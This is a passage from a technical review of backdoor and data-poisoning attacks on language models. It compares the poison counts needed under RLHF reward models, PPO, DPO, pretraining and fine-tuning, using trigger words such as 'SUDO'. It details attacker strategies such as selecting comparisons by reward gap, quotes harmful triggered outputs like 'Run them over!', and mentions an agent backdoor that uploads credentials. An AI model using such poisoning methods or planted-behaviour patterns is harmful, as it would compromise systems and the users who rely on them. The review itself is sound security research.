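The size of the score gap matters too. Imagine that the policy has only two possible answers to a prompt, one harmful and one harmless. The policy that best balances reward against the penalty satisfies

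$$\frac{\pi(\text{harmful})}{\pi(\text{harmless})} = \frac{\pi_0(\text{harmful})}{\pi_0(\text{harmless})} \times \exp\left(\frac{r(\text{harmful}) - r(\text{harmless})}{\beta}\right)$$

where π₀ is the starting policy, π is the trained one and β is the strength of the penalty. Take β = 0.3, the value Sanderson and colleagues used, and a starting policy that gives the harmful answer 1% of the time. If the reward model scores the harmful answer 0.1 points higher, the trained policy gives it 1.4% of the time. If the gap is 3 points, the figure is over 99%. Yet both reward models would count as fully reversed on this pair.

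The starting policy matters just as much. With the same 3-point gap but a starting probability of one in a million, the trained policy would give the harmful answer only about 2% of the time. Even that is probably too high, because PPO learns from the answers it samples and might never sample one this rare.

Nika and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for their simplified reward model. Their upper bound on the number of poisoned comparisons needed has a term that grows with the square of β and roughly with the square of the distance between the starting policy and the attacker's target policy. But there is no general way to convert one threshold into the other. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* points out that the effect of a reward error on the final policy can depend on the learning algorithm, the penalty and the type of policy.

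### The backdoor at 5%

Rando and Tramèr tested each policy on 224 random prompts from the test set, with and without "SUDO". They trained policies with 7 and 13 billion parameters, using 7-billion-parameter reward models for both. At both sizes, the backdoor emerged at 5% poisoning and was stronger at 10%. Without poisoning, adding "SUDO" had no effect.

One test prompt asks whether it would be best to run over someone standing in front of your car who won't move. With "SUDO" added, the smaller policy trained at 4% poisoning replies "Please don't do this." At 5%, the smaller policy tells a rambling story about a truck driver and never really answers, but the larger policy says yes. At 10%, the smaller policy replies "Run them over!"

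The reward models behind these answers were much more alike, with triggered accuracy of 30.4% at 4% poisoning and 28.2% at 5%. By this measure, the reward model was already close to a full reversal at 4%, while the backdoor did not yet work in the policy. The policy's threshold lies between about 1,700 and 2,130 comparisons. Those limits are fairly imprecise because Rando and Tramèr judged success from the distribution of scores, without setting a numerical cut-off.

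Rando and Tramèr suggest another reason why so much poison is needed. Human annotators often disagree, so RLHF has to tolerate wrong labels, and this tolerance may also protect it against poisoned ones. This can't be the main explanation for the gap between the two thresholds, because only the reward model learns from the labels, and its rankings already reversed at 0.5%.

A narrower attack needed fewer poisoned comparisons. When Rando and Tramèr poisoned only the most harmful conversations about murder, a poisoning rate of 3% was enough to make the policy harmful on that topic, with limited spread to others. This fits the explanation above, since the policy trains on triggered prompts that are all similar and so has to generalise less.

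### Two passes at 3%

Poisoning at 3% also worked for harmful requests in general if PPO made two passes over the prompts instead of one. The backdoor was weaker than at 5%, which Rando and Tramèr take as a sign that the poisoning rate matters more than the number of poisoned prompts seen during training. The table compares the runs, with counts calculated from the rates.

| Run | Distinct poisoned comparisons | Exposures during PPO | Reward model's triggered accuracy | Backdoor in the policy |
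|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3%, one pass | about 1,280 | about 1,280 | 38.2% | No |
| 3%, two passes | about 1,280 | about 2,550 | 38.2% | Yes, but weaker than at 5% |
| 5%, one pass | about 2,130 | about 2,130 | 28.2% | Yes |

The policy trained for two passes at 3% poisoning saw more triggered prompts than the one trained at 5%, about 2,550 against 2,130, but learned the backdoor less well. So the number of exposures alone doesn't determine the result. The result would also be expected if the number of distinct poisoned comparisons were what mattered, since the 3% run had 40% fewer of them and repeating a prompt may teach less than showing a new one.

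The reward models also differ. The one trained at 3% still ranked 38.2% of triggered pairs correctly, so it rewarded harmful answers less reliably, and a second pass of PPO doesn't change that. Rando and Tramèr could have reduced this problem by using their 13-billion-parameter reward models, whose triggered accuracy was almost the same at 3% (29.5%) as at 5% (28.7%). They used only the smaller ones for PPO to save money. To separate the effect of the poisoning rate from that of the number of distinct poisoned comparisons, they would also have needed to keep the 2,130 poisoned comparisons and add more clean ones.

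The 5% threshold is for one pass of training. The two-pass result shows that it isn't fixed, so a developer who trains for longer may need to worry about a smaller percentage.

### A behaviour the policy already has

Rando and Tramèr also poisoned the supervised fine-tuning data, so their policies had already trained on poisoned examples when PPO began. Fine-tuning alone didn't produce the general backdoor, even at poisoning rates of 5% and 10%, but it may still have made harmful answers after "SUDO" common enough for PPO to sample and reinforce.

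This would explain why Sanderson and colleagues found that poisoned comparisons had almost no effect on the policy unless the fine-tuning data was poisoned too. In models based on Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, they poisoned 5% of the comparisons (more than 2,000) and replaced 0.5% of the 4,500 refusals in the fine-tuning data with harmful answers. Those replacements, only about 22 examples, were enough for the trigger to clearly make the final policy's answers more harmful.

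Poisoning the fine-tuning data was not enough on its own either. With 2% of the refusals replaced, more than 90% of triggered requests succeeded before PPO, but almost none did after PPO with a clean reward model. When Sanderson and colleagues added a round of training on clean comparisons before PPO, it largely suppressed the behaviour, and the poisoned reward model could not restore it.

This seems to conflict with Rando and Tramèr's remark that their attack also works when the fine-tuning data is clean. The results may differ because a model trained on 4,500 refusals almost never complies with a harmful request, which leaves PPO almost no compliant responses to reinforce. Rando and Tramèr fine-tuned on ordinary helpful and harmless conversations, which may have left their models less likely to refuse. If so, the policy threshold depends heavily on how firmly the starting model refuses,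 and 2,130 comparisons could be far too few for a model that refuses more firmly.

An attack without a reward model gives more direct evidence that the policy first has to produce the behaviour by chance. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) poisoned reinforcement learning in which a program checks answers to problems such as maths questions. Their triggered prompts combined a problem with a harmful request so that a policy that refused the request also missed the reward for the problem. They kept only prompts on which other models sometimes complied with the request and solved the problem. On one set of harmful requests, the backdoored policy complied 59% of the time, compared with 9% when they skipped this filter.

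With the filter, about 200 such prompts worked roughly equally well across datasets of different sizes. This conflicts with Rando and Tramèr's view that the poisoning rate matters more than the number of poisoned examples, although training here made five passes over the data and used a quite different reward. Guo and colleagues also compared methods at equal numbers of poisoned samples and found RLHF the hardest to backdoor.

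### When planted answers take over

Baumgärtner and colleagues trained their policies with a simpler method than PPO. For each prompt, the policy generated 32 answers, the reward model scored them, and the policy learned to imitate the highest-scoring one. They repeated this for three rounds. The reward model can only select from those 32 answers. An answer that the policy generates once in 100 tries appears among the 32 for about 28% of prompts, and one that it generates once in 1,000 tries for about 3%.

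An attack counted as successful if the planted mentions became more common over the rounds and reached at least 10% of answers. Attacks succeeded for 18 of the 24 combinations of dataset, target and sentiment, and in nine of these the policy mentioned the target as intended in more than 95% of its answers.

Baumgärtner and colleagues identify two conditions. With one exception, no attack succeeded unless the reward model preferred planted answers to the original chosen ones at least 82.8% of the time. And every attack succeeded if the fine-tuned policy already produced the wanted mentions more than 5.3% of the time before the first round. Sorting their 24 results by both conditions shows how they relate:

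| Wanted mentions before the first round | Reward model's preference for planted answers | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| More than 5.3% | At least 82.8% | 12 of 12 |
| More than 5.3% | Below 82.8% | No cases |
| 5.3% or less | At least 82.8% | 5 of 8 |
| 5.3% or less | Below 82.8% | 1 of 4 |

Both conditions fit the mechanism, since one is how strongly the reward model favours the planted answers and the other is how often those answers come up for it to score. But the third row shows that a reward-model preference of 82.8% doesn't guarantee success. The second row is empty, so we can't tell from these results whether frequent mentions would make up for a weak preference in the reward model.

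Baumgärtner and colleagues used a reward model trained without poison to choose among the poisoned policies' answers. It picked few planted answers until most of the answers mentioned the target.

The conditions also leave a lot unexplained. Before the first round, 3.1% of answers in HH-RLHF mentioned refugees flatteringly, and 3.2% of those in SHP did the same for Coca-Cola. The two reward models scored the planted answer higher in 95.4% and 94.0% of pairs, respectively. After three rounds, the HH-RLHF policy praised refugees in 99.7% of its answers, while the SHP policy praised Coca-Cola in 6.1%. One likely reason is that a planted answer has to outscore 31 others at once, not just one, so the margin matters.

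Baumgärtner and colleagues trained policies with only one amount of poison per dataset, 2,000 comparisons for HH-RLHF and 3,500 for SHP, so their experiments don't show the minimum needed to backdoor a policy. Half the poison might have been enough for some HH-RLHF targets, since reward models trained with 1,000 mixed comparisons still preferred planted answers 86.2% of the time on average. But the planted answers also went into the fine-tuning data, 1,000 of them for HH-RLHF and 2,000 for SHP. Halving the poison would therefore probably make the wanted mentions rarer in the policy's initial answers, as well as weaken the reward model.

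## Poisoned comparisons without a separate reward model

Some developers skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the comparisons, commonly with direct preference optimisation (DPO). A 2025 paper reports that an attacker must poison 0.5% of the comparisons under DPO and at least 4% under PPO, but most of that difference comes from how the attacker chose the comparisons. DPO may still need less poison than PPO, because the attacker's comparisons already contain a harmful answer and the chatbot never has to produce one by chance.

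### The reward inside the policy

The previous section gave a formula for the policy that best balances reward against the penalty. It starts from the gap between two scores and gives the change in the two answers' relative probability. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, run the formula backwards, so that a policy's probabilities imply a score gap:

$$r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected}) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(\text{chosen})}{\pi_0(\text{chosen})} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(\text{rejected})}{\pi_0(\text{rejected})}$$

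As before, π is the policy in training, π₀ is the fixed starting policy (the reference model) and β is the strength of the penalty. Putting the right-hand side into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(\text{chosen})}{\pi_0(\text{chosen})} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(\text{rejected})}{\pi_0(\text{rejected})}\right)$$

The implicit reward of an answer is β log(π/π₀), where π is the answer's probability under the trained model and π₀ is its probability before training. An answer gets a high implicit reward if training has made it more probable. The exact reward also includes a term that depends only on the prompt, but this term cancels because only differences in reward between answers to the same prompt matter.

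Before training, the two policies are identical, so every gap is zero and every comparison starts at a preference of 50%. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has to reach the 1.5-point gap from the earlier example, which corresponds to a preference of 82%. The ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the rejected answer's must then grow by a factor of e¹⁵, or about 3.3 million. If the chosen answer is 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) long and the rejected answer's probability stays the same, each token has to become only about 16% more probable on average.

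DPO results are informative about reward models because DPO uses the same data and the same form of loss. A swapped label shifts DPO's implicit reward in the same way that it shifts a reward model's score. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the implicit reward can represent any reward function, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. A DPO policy can therefore have a backdoor as defined at the start, with its implicit reward reversing when the trigger appears.

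Although an implicit reward model can represent the same rewards as a separate one, it may not learn the same ones from limited data. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) found in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* that the implicit model fits its training comparisons about as well as a separate model but generalises less well, especially when the test data differs from the training data.

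In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the gap between implicit and ordinary reward models to the implicit models' greater sensitivity to wording. They trained both kinds from the same six language models. The implicit models were less accurate when the test answers had been paraphrased or translated, but did as well or better on maths and code. An ordinary reward model scores an internal representation of the whole answer, and answers with similar meanings can have similar representations. Raising an implicit reward means making particular tokens more probable, which may not raise the reward of an answer that makes the same point in other words. A planted preference might therefore spread less easily to new answers under DPO, so the number of poisoned comparisons needed under DPO is at best a rough guide to the number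 needed for an ordinary reward model.

### The same poison in 22 models

*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest DPO experiment, testing 22 language models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The supervised fine-tuning data is clean, and the poisoned comparisons enter only at the DPO stage, which makes one pass over the data. The trigger is an ordinary question, "What do you think?", at the end of the prompt.

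One attack, content injection, is meant to make the policy mention a target (Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration). Fu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini add the target to the chosen answer and left the rejected answer unchanged. They poisoned 4,824 (3%) of the 160,800 comparisons in Anthropic's combined helpfulness and harmlessness data. They measured success as how often the policy mentions the target when the prompt contains the trigger, minus how often a model trained on clean data does.

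The other attack, alignment deterioration, is closer to Rando and Tramèr's. It swaps the labels in 3,098 of the 61,966 comparisons (5%) in UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates answers separately for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. Fu and colleagues picked pairs that were nearly equal overall but far apart on the quality under attack, so the swaps would be hard to notice. They measured success by how much that quality dropped when the trigger was present, as scored by a separate reward model.

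A single threshold for DPO would hide how much the results vary by model, target and the quality being measured. With the same 4,824 comparisons, the average success of content injection ranged from 0.7% in one model to 82% in another, and model size alone doesn't explain the differences. Tesla was a particularly hard target, with success below 10% in 16 of the 22 models. In the label-swapping attack, helpfulness fell by between 21 and 58 points in every model, while honesty never fell by more than 12 points.

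The weak results may be partly due to the design of the content-injection comparisons. In the Tesla comparisons, the reward model that Fu and colleagues used for scoring gives the rewritten answers an average of 59.5, against 55.3 for the rejected ones. A policy can therefore fit many of these comparisons by preferring the better answer, without learning anything about Tesla. Swapped labels contradict the normal ranking, so a policy can't fit them this way.

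Training for longer didn't necessarily help the attack either. Fu and colleagues trained Yi-1.5-9B, the most resistant model, for up to five passes, or about 24,000 exposures to the 4,824 poisoned comparisons. Mentions of Tesla and Trump generally became more common, but the increase stayed below 10 percentage points and sometimes shrank with further training.

### What log-linear means

Fu and colleagues also varied the content-injection dose from 0.01% to 5%, or from about 16 to 8,040 comparisons, in three of the models. They describe the relation between dose and effect as log-linear and fit equations of the form

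$$\log f = a\,r + b$$

where *f* is the frequency of the target in triggered answers and *r* is the poisoning rate. For mentions of Tesla by Llama 3 8B, *a* is 143.37 and *b* is −7.41. For Phi-2, a smaller model from Microsoft, they are 93.94 and −7.22. The table shows what these two equations predict.

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned comparisons | Phi-2 mentions Tesla | Llama 3 8B mentions Tesla |
|---|---|---|---|
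| None | 0 | 0.07% | 0.06% |
| 1% | 1,608 | 0.19% | 0.25% |
| 2% | 3,216 | 0.48% | 1.1% |
| 3% | 4,824 | 1.2% | 4.5% |
| 4% | 6,432 | 3.1% | 19% |
| 5% | 8,040 | 8.0% | 79% |

Each extra 1,608 comparisons multiplies the frequency by about 2.6 for Phi-2 and 4.2 for Llama 3 8B. This factor is the same from 1% to 2% as from 4% to 5%, so there is no real threshold. The Llama curve seems to have one at around 4% on a graph with a linear scale, because multiplying a very low frequency adds little and multiplying a higher one adds much more.

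The threshold then depends on the definition of success. By the same equation, Llama 3 8B mentions Tesla in 1% of triggered answers after about 3,150 poisoned comparisons, in 10% after 5,730 and in 50% after 7,530. Someone who tested only poisoning rates of 1% and 5% would see the attack fail completely at the lower rate and work at the higher one.

Fu and colleagues' equations predict little effect from small doses of poison, which contradicts their conclusion that even a minimal amount can substantially change a model's behaviour. With 212 poisoned comparisons, the Llama equation predicts about six mentions of Tesla in the 8,552 test answers, compared with five from the clean model.

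The equations also can't hold over the whole range, because a frequency can't exceed 100%. At a dose of 3%, the equation for mentions of Trump by Llama 3 8B predicts 189%, but the measured figure was about 86%. The Tesla equation for Qwen-1.5-14B is too low at the same dose, predicting 6.5% against a measured 65%, so that curve seems to rise faster than the fit suggests. The log-linear pattern is therefore a reasonable description of some low frequencies, but it doesn't rule out a sharper jump in some models. It also can't separate the effect of the poisoning rate from that of the number of poisoned comparisons, because the size of the dataset never changes.

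### The contrast between 0.5% and 4%

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues reported the low figure for DPO in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* (AAAI 2025). They poisoned the same harmlessness data as Rando and Tramèr in the same way, so a rate of 0.5% is again about 212 comparisons. They trained 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma for two to five passes over the data.

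Pathmanathan and colleagues introduced methods for choosing which comparisons to poison. In the most effective one, the attacker first trains a DPO policy on the clean data, then calculates the implicit reward gap for every comparison and poisons those with the largest gaps. The clean policy ranks these comparisons most confidently, so swapping their labels produces the highest loss and the strongest training signal. Selecting comparisons by the direction of their gradients worked better than random selection but less well than selecting by reward gap. Spreading the selected prompts over different kinds of harm did not clearly improve the attack.

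GPT-4 rated how harmful the answers to 200 test prompts were, from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance with a harmful request). An unpoisoned reward model also compared the answers with and without the trigger. The table gives the reward model's scores after five passes, taken from the longer preprint, *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* (2025). Higher scores mean that the trigger makes the answers more harmful.

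| Model | 212 random | 212 selected | 425 selected | 1,700 random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.08 | 2.46 | 2.95 | 3.02 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.14 | 1.62 | 4.57 | 3.01 |
| Gemma 7B | −0.12 | 2.49 | 5.00 | 5.25 |

With 212 randomly chosen comparisons, the trigger has almost no effect. The claim that 0.5% is enough therefore applies only to selected comparisons, whereas the PPO figure of at least 4% comes from random ones. The preprint acknowledges that DPO also needed 4% to 5% with random selection. It also compares the two methods directly with 10% of comparisons poisoned at random and finds similar results, but 10% is well above both thresholds, so the test can't show which method is easier to backdoor near them.

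Selecting which comparisons to poison seems to help attacks on DPO, though it didn't help against PPO. Rando and Tramèr found that poisoning the comparisons with the largest reward gaps made their attack no more efficient. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that the two stages of RLHF, reward learning and then PPO, make this kind of selection less effective. That is plausible, but the two papers differ in other ways too, and neither tested selected poison on both DPO and PPO.

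Even for DPO, the results only partly support the 0.5% figure. The support is strongest for Llama 2, where GPT-4 rated the answers 3.42 on average with 212 selected comparisons and 3.43 with 1,700 random ones. In Mistral and Gemma, 212 selected comparisons had only about half the effect of 1,700 random ones. In all three models, 425 selected comparisons did about as well as 1,700 random ones, or better, so it is safer to claim a fourfold reduction in poisoned comparisons than the eightfold one implied by comparing 0.5% with 4%.

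The number of training passes also matters. When Llama 2 was trained for two passes, GPT-4 rated its answers almost the same with 212 selected comparisons (2.09) as with 212 random ones (1.99). The score rose to 3.42 only after five passes, or about 1,060 exposures. PPO's 5% threshold is for a single pass.

Pathmanathan and colleagues also tested poisoning 0.1% of the data, about 43 comparisons. At that level, the selected poison did no better than the random poison in Llama 2, even after five passes. If success means a clearly more harmful policy, the threshold for selected poison in this model is between 43 and 212 comparisons.

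This selection requires the full clean dataset, a model trained on it and the freedom to alter any comparison, so an annotator who only writes and labels their own comparisons couldn't carry it out. The best choices also depend on the model. The comparisons selected for Llama 2 had almost no overlap with those selected for Mistral or Gemma, which shared only 22% of their top 0.5% with each other.

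The choice of which examples to poison can matter in other kinds of backdoor attack too. *Pick Your Poison* reports success rates from 3% to 80% in Llama 3 8B when only that choice changed. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* defines the attacker's problem as finding the fewest label flips that bring a DPO policy close to a target policy. A threshold measured with random poison is therefore an upper limit on how many poisoned comparisons a well-informed attacker needs.

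### Ranking an answer and writing it

In Rando and Tramèr's experiment, flipping 212 randomly chosen comparisons made a reward model rank most triggered pairs wrongly. Pathmanathan and colleagues randomly flipped the same number in the same dataset, and their DPO policies' answers did not change. DPO could still have learned the reversed ranking, because they measured only what the policies wrote.

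*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* measures both for a different backdoor, meant to make the policy speak negatively about AI whenever the prompt concerns AI. In each poisoned comparison, the chosen answer is negative about AI and the rejected answer gives similar information without the negativity. These comparisons made up 10% of the training data. The paper doesn't give the size of the training set, but 10% of all 160,800 comparisons in Anthropic's data would be 16,080.

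| Model | Poisoned training pairs ranked as the attacker wants, before and after | New prompts with a negative answer, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 6.5% → 98.7% | 1% → 30% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.3% → 99.6% | 1% → 7% |

After one pass of DPO, both models assigned a higher probability to the attacker's answer in nearly every poisoned training pair. Qwen had learned these rankings slightly better than the other model, but it gave a negative answer to only 7% of new prompts about AI.

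The DPO loss allows this because it compares only two answers, while a policy can write many others. Suppose a policy starts out giving negative answers 1% of the time, neutral answers like the rejected one 20% of the time and other neutral answers 79% of the time. If training raises the share of negative answers to 5% and lowers the share of answers like the rejected one to 1%, the ranking has reversed, but 95% of the answers are still neutral. The loss can also fall while the chosen answer becomes less probable, as long as the rejected one becomes less probable faster.

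Razin and colleagues trained a small language model with a DPO-style loss to prefer routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start over routes that don't. The model ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly but never generated a correct route. They also prove that an implicit reward can put every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin δ even if the chance of writing a correct answer grows by at most a factor of exp(δ/β). If δ is 0.5 and β is 0.1, that factor is about 148, so a behaviour that started in one in a million answers would still appear in only about 0.015% of them.

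The BenchDoor figures don't isolate this effect, however. The paper tests rankings on training pairs and answers on new prompts, so part of the gap could come from poor generalisation. Ranking accuracy on new triggered pairs or answers to the training prompts would help separate the two explanations, but the paper reports neither. Each configuration also had only one training run.

Results from supervised fine-tuning suggest that the training method is at least partly responsible. When Fu and colleagues moved their content-injection poison from the DPO stage to supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate the planted answers, average success rose from 3.6% to 86% in Phi-2 and from 43% to 95% in Llama 3 8B. Imitation raises the probability of the planted answer itself, whereas DPO increases its lead over one alternative.

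DPO can still produce a planted behaviour reliably. In *DPOison-VL*, Jian and Yang (2026) imperceptibly altered training images to attack models that answer questions about images, using no trigger and no false labels. One task was to make the model mistake Donald Trump for Joe Biden. Their best result was a 98% success rate with 2% of the data poisoned, judged by what the model wrote about new, unaltered images. The gap between ranking and writing may be smaller here because naming a person leaves few plausible alternatives, whereas a chatbot can discuss AI in many ways without being negative about it.

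## Nearly constant poison counts in pretraining and supervised fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues varied the poison count and the amount of clean data independently, which none of the experiments on comparisons described so far did. They studied two earlier stages of training, pretraining (in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection) and supervised fine-tuning. At both stages, success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model saw, and adding clean data changed little. They didn't test reward models, so the finding may not carry over to them.

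### 250 documents among billions of tokens

For the pretraining experiment, Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of a given amount of computation, so the smallest trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. They also trained the two smallest models on half and on twice as many tokens. They trained each of the eight combinations of model and dataset size with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, using three random seeds each time, for a total of 72 models.

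The backdoor makes a model write gibberish after the word "SUDO" in angle brackets. A poisoned document starts with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The measure of success was how much the trigger raised the perplexity of a model's output, which is roughly how unpredictable the text is. A rise of more than 50 meant the text had visibly broken down.

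With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed, so the threshold for this backdoor lies between 100 and 250 documents. 250 documents make up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If the attack required a fixed share of the tokens, an attacker who needed 250 documents against the smallest model would need about 5,400 against the largest.

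The comparison across model sizes is confounded because the larger models also had more data. Larger models tend to learn more from each example, which might make them easier to poison and hide a real effect of dilution. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that both effects could be present. The runs with half and double the usual data are a cleaner test because model size stays fixed, and the attack worked about equally well in those runs too. But they cover only a fourfold range of dataset sizes, compared with twentyfold in the headline result.

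*TARE* (2026) reports a similar number for a much smaller model (410 million parameters). The attack succeeded 60% to 79% of the time with 50 poisoned documents, depending on the random seed, and 100% of the time with 250. The paper presents this as reproducing the constant-count result, but its experiments varied only the amount of poison, so they can't show that the number is independent of the dataset's size.

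### Which part of the fine-tuning data grew

The fine-tuning experiments cover a wider range. Souly and colleagues started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chatbot that already refuses most harmful requests, and tried to make it comply whenever three Latin-sounding words followed the request. Each training set mixed three kinds of example:

| Kind of example | Prompt | Answer | How many |
|---|---|---|---|
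| Poisoned | Harmful request with the trigger | Harmful answer | The poison count |
| Honest refusal | Harmful request without the trigger | Refusal | Same as the poison count |
| Ordinary instruction | Harmless request | Normal answer | All the rest |

They trained for one pass in batches of 32 and had GPT-4o judge whether the resulting model complied. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. A similar experiment on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service showed the same pattern, though that model needed more poisoned examples than Llama.

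The table shows a limit to this result. A set of 100,000 examples with 50 poisoned ones also contains 50 refusals, and the other 99,900 examples are harmless instructions. Those instructions contain neither harmful requests nor the trigger, so they don't train the model against the backdoor. A larger safety dataset would normally contain more refusals too, but the experiment never tested a small number of poisoned examples alongside thousands of refusals. It also included no clean counterexamples, meaning harmful requests that contain the trigger and still get a refusal.

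Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, used the same matched design and found a threshold of about 50 poisoned examples. Each poisoned example pairs a harmful request ending in a trigger word with the one-word reply "Sure", so the poison contains no harmful answers. Above the threshold, the fine-tuned models said "Sure" to nearly every triggered request, and the Llama models often went on to give a harmful answer. The threshold was about the same for datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples. But since Tan and colleagues also added one refusal per poisoned example, their result doesn't show what a large number of refusals would do.

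Another experiment by Souly and colleagues comes closer to testing clean data that works against the backdoor. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo to answer in German when the trigger was present. Every clean example was an English question with an English answer, so the added clean data reinforced the behaviour that the backdoor had to override. With 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 training examples, the attack success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. That is at least 5% of the smallest dataset but less than 0.1% of the largest. Because training on the largest dataset was expensive, they ran most poison counts there only once and could easily have missed a modest rise in the number needed.

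In other settings, the kind of clean data can matter a lot. When Clarke and colleagues replaced all the clean number lists in their experiment with general instructions, the model never answered in German. Adding instructions while keeping some of the lists only weakened the effect. So a finding that clean data makes little difference may not hold when the content of that data changes as well as its amount.

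### What the fitted equations predict

Souly and colleagues also looked for formulas that relate the attack success rate (ASR) to the poison count *b* and the total number of training examples *n*. For the Llama experiment they give

$$\text{ASR} = 0.86\,n^{-0.86^{\,b}}$$

The power applies to 0.86 first. As *b* grows, 0.86 to the power *b* shrinks towards zero, *n* to that tiny negative power approaches 1, and success approaches a ceiling of 86%. To find the count needed for 60% success, set the left side to 0.6 and solve for *b*:

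$$b = \frac{\ln\left(\dfrac{\ln n}{\ln(0.86/0.6)}\right)}{\ln(1/0.86)} \approx \frac{\ln(\ln n / 0.36)}{0.151}$$

For 1,000 examples, ln *n* is 6.91 and *b* is about 20. *b* depends on the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size, which grows extremely slowly, so squaring the size, say from 1,000 to a million, adds fewer than five poisoned examples. The table compares this with the formula for the German backdoor in GPT-3.5, which is ASR = (2/*n*) to the power 0.9^*b*.

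| Training examples | Poison for 60% success, Llama | Poison for 80% success, GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 32 |
| 10,000 | 21 | 35 |
| 100,000 | 23 | 37 |

The GPT-3.5 column doesn't match the experiment. Souly and colleagues report that 80% success took 50 to 90 poisoned examples, but their equation gives 32 to 37. For 50 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000, the equation predicts 97% success. They list an average error of less than one percentage point for the fit, which is hard to reconcile with this mismatch, so the printed equation may contain a mistake.

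The Llama equation also calls for caution. The formulas come from symbolic regression, in which a program tries many combinations of operations such as multiplication and exponentiation and keeps a simple one that fits. Souly and colleagues warn that small changes to the data or the permitted operations can produce a different formula. They also say they looked for a formula that included the dataset size, so its appearance in the two fine-tuning equations is not by itself evidence that size matters. The equations illustrate how flat the relationship looks between 1,000 and 100,000 examples, but I wouldn't trust them for a dataset of a billion.

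### Learning rate, batches and order

Dilution may matter so little because adding clean data also adds training updates. In batches of 32, one pass over 1,000 examples makes about 31 updates, and one pass over 100,000 makes about 3,100. Fifty poisoned examples are much rarer per batch in the larger run, but each still contributes a thirty-second of one update. Their combined contribution is roughly the same in both runs, so clean data should weaken the backdoor only to the extent that it moves the model in the opposite direction.

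If this explanation is right, the size of each update should matter a lot, and it did when Souly and colleagues varied the learning rate for the German backdoor. With the dataset kept at 1,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success fell from 90 at the lowest rate to 20 at the highest. This 4.5-fold difference was larger than the one produced by changing the dataset's size a hundredfold. Llama also needed more poison at lower learning rates.

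Souly and colleagues resumed the pretraining of Pythia-6.9B, an open model with published checkpoints, and trained it to switch from English to German after the trigger. They varied how often a batch contained poison and how much of that batch was poisoned, from 10% to 50%. Success depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen, but the model needed more of them when they made up a larger share of each poisoned batch. They suggest this is because learning the backdoor takes a certain number of successive updates, and a heavily poisoned batch uses many examples on a single update. An attacker whose documents are scattered across the web wouldn't normally have this problem.

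The order of the data can make the number of poisoned examples needed depend on dataset size. Souly and colleagues spread the poison at random in their main Llama experiments. When they put it all at the start instead, training on the harmless instructions that followed weakened the backdoor, and 100,000 of them removed it almost completely. When they put the poison at the end, 100 examples worked but 20 did not, and more were needed after 10,000 harmless examples than after 1,000. They have no good explanation for this increase. In their Pythia experiments, by contrast, models that had already trained on 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 clean batches all learned the German backdoor from about four fully poisoned batches.

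Repeating poisoned examples can partly replace having more of them. Clarke and colleagues compared one pass over 50,000 poisoned and a million clean examples with ten passes over a tenth of each, which kept the number of exposures the same. The rate of German answers averaged 84% in the single-pass runs and 72% and 77% in two sets of ten-pass runs, a drop of only about ten points with a tenth as many distinct poisoned examples.

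Later training is a more serious obstacle for the attacker. Souly and colleagues took GPT-3.5 models with a working German backdoor, planted with 90 or 180 poisoned examples out of 10,000, and trained them further on German questions with English answers. About 100 of these new examples brought the success rate below 30%, although nearly 10,000 English answers in the original mix had not prevented the backdoor. Like the original English examples, the new ones didn't contain the trigger, but they taught the model not to answer in German, and the model saw them last. In Pythia, similar training removed the backdoor almost completely, while continued pretraining on ordinary text weakened it only slowly.

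*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found that clean supervised fine-tuning similarly weakened poison that makes a model favour one entity over another without a trigger. In a model with 65 million parameters, poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining tokens raised the preference for the promoted entity by 18.6 percentage points, which fell to 7.4 points after the fine-tuning. The effect grew gradually with the share of poisoned tokens, from 3.0 points at 0.001%, so this kind of poisoning has no obvious threshold count.

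### A hidden tool call that took about 1,000 examples

The backdoor in *SilentCall* makes an AI agent upload the user's credentials when the system date is in 2026, while continuing its assigned task. None of the 161 training runs reached 90% success with fewer than 750 poisoned examples. That is about ten times the count for the German backdoor in GPT-3.5, even though the model trained on each example twice.

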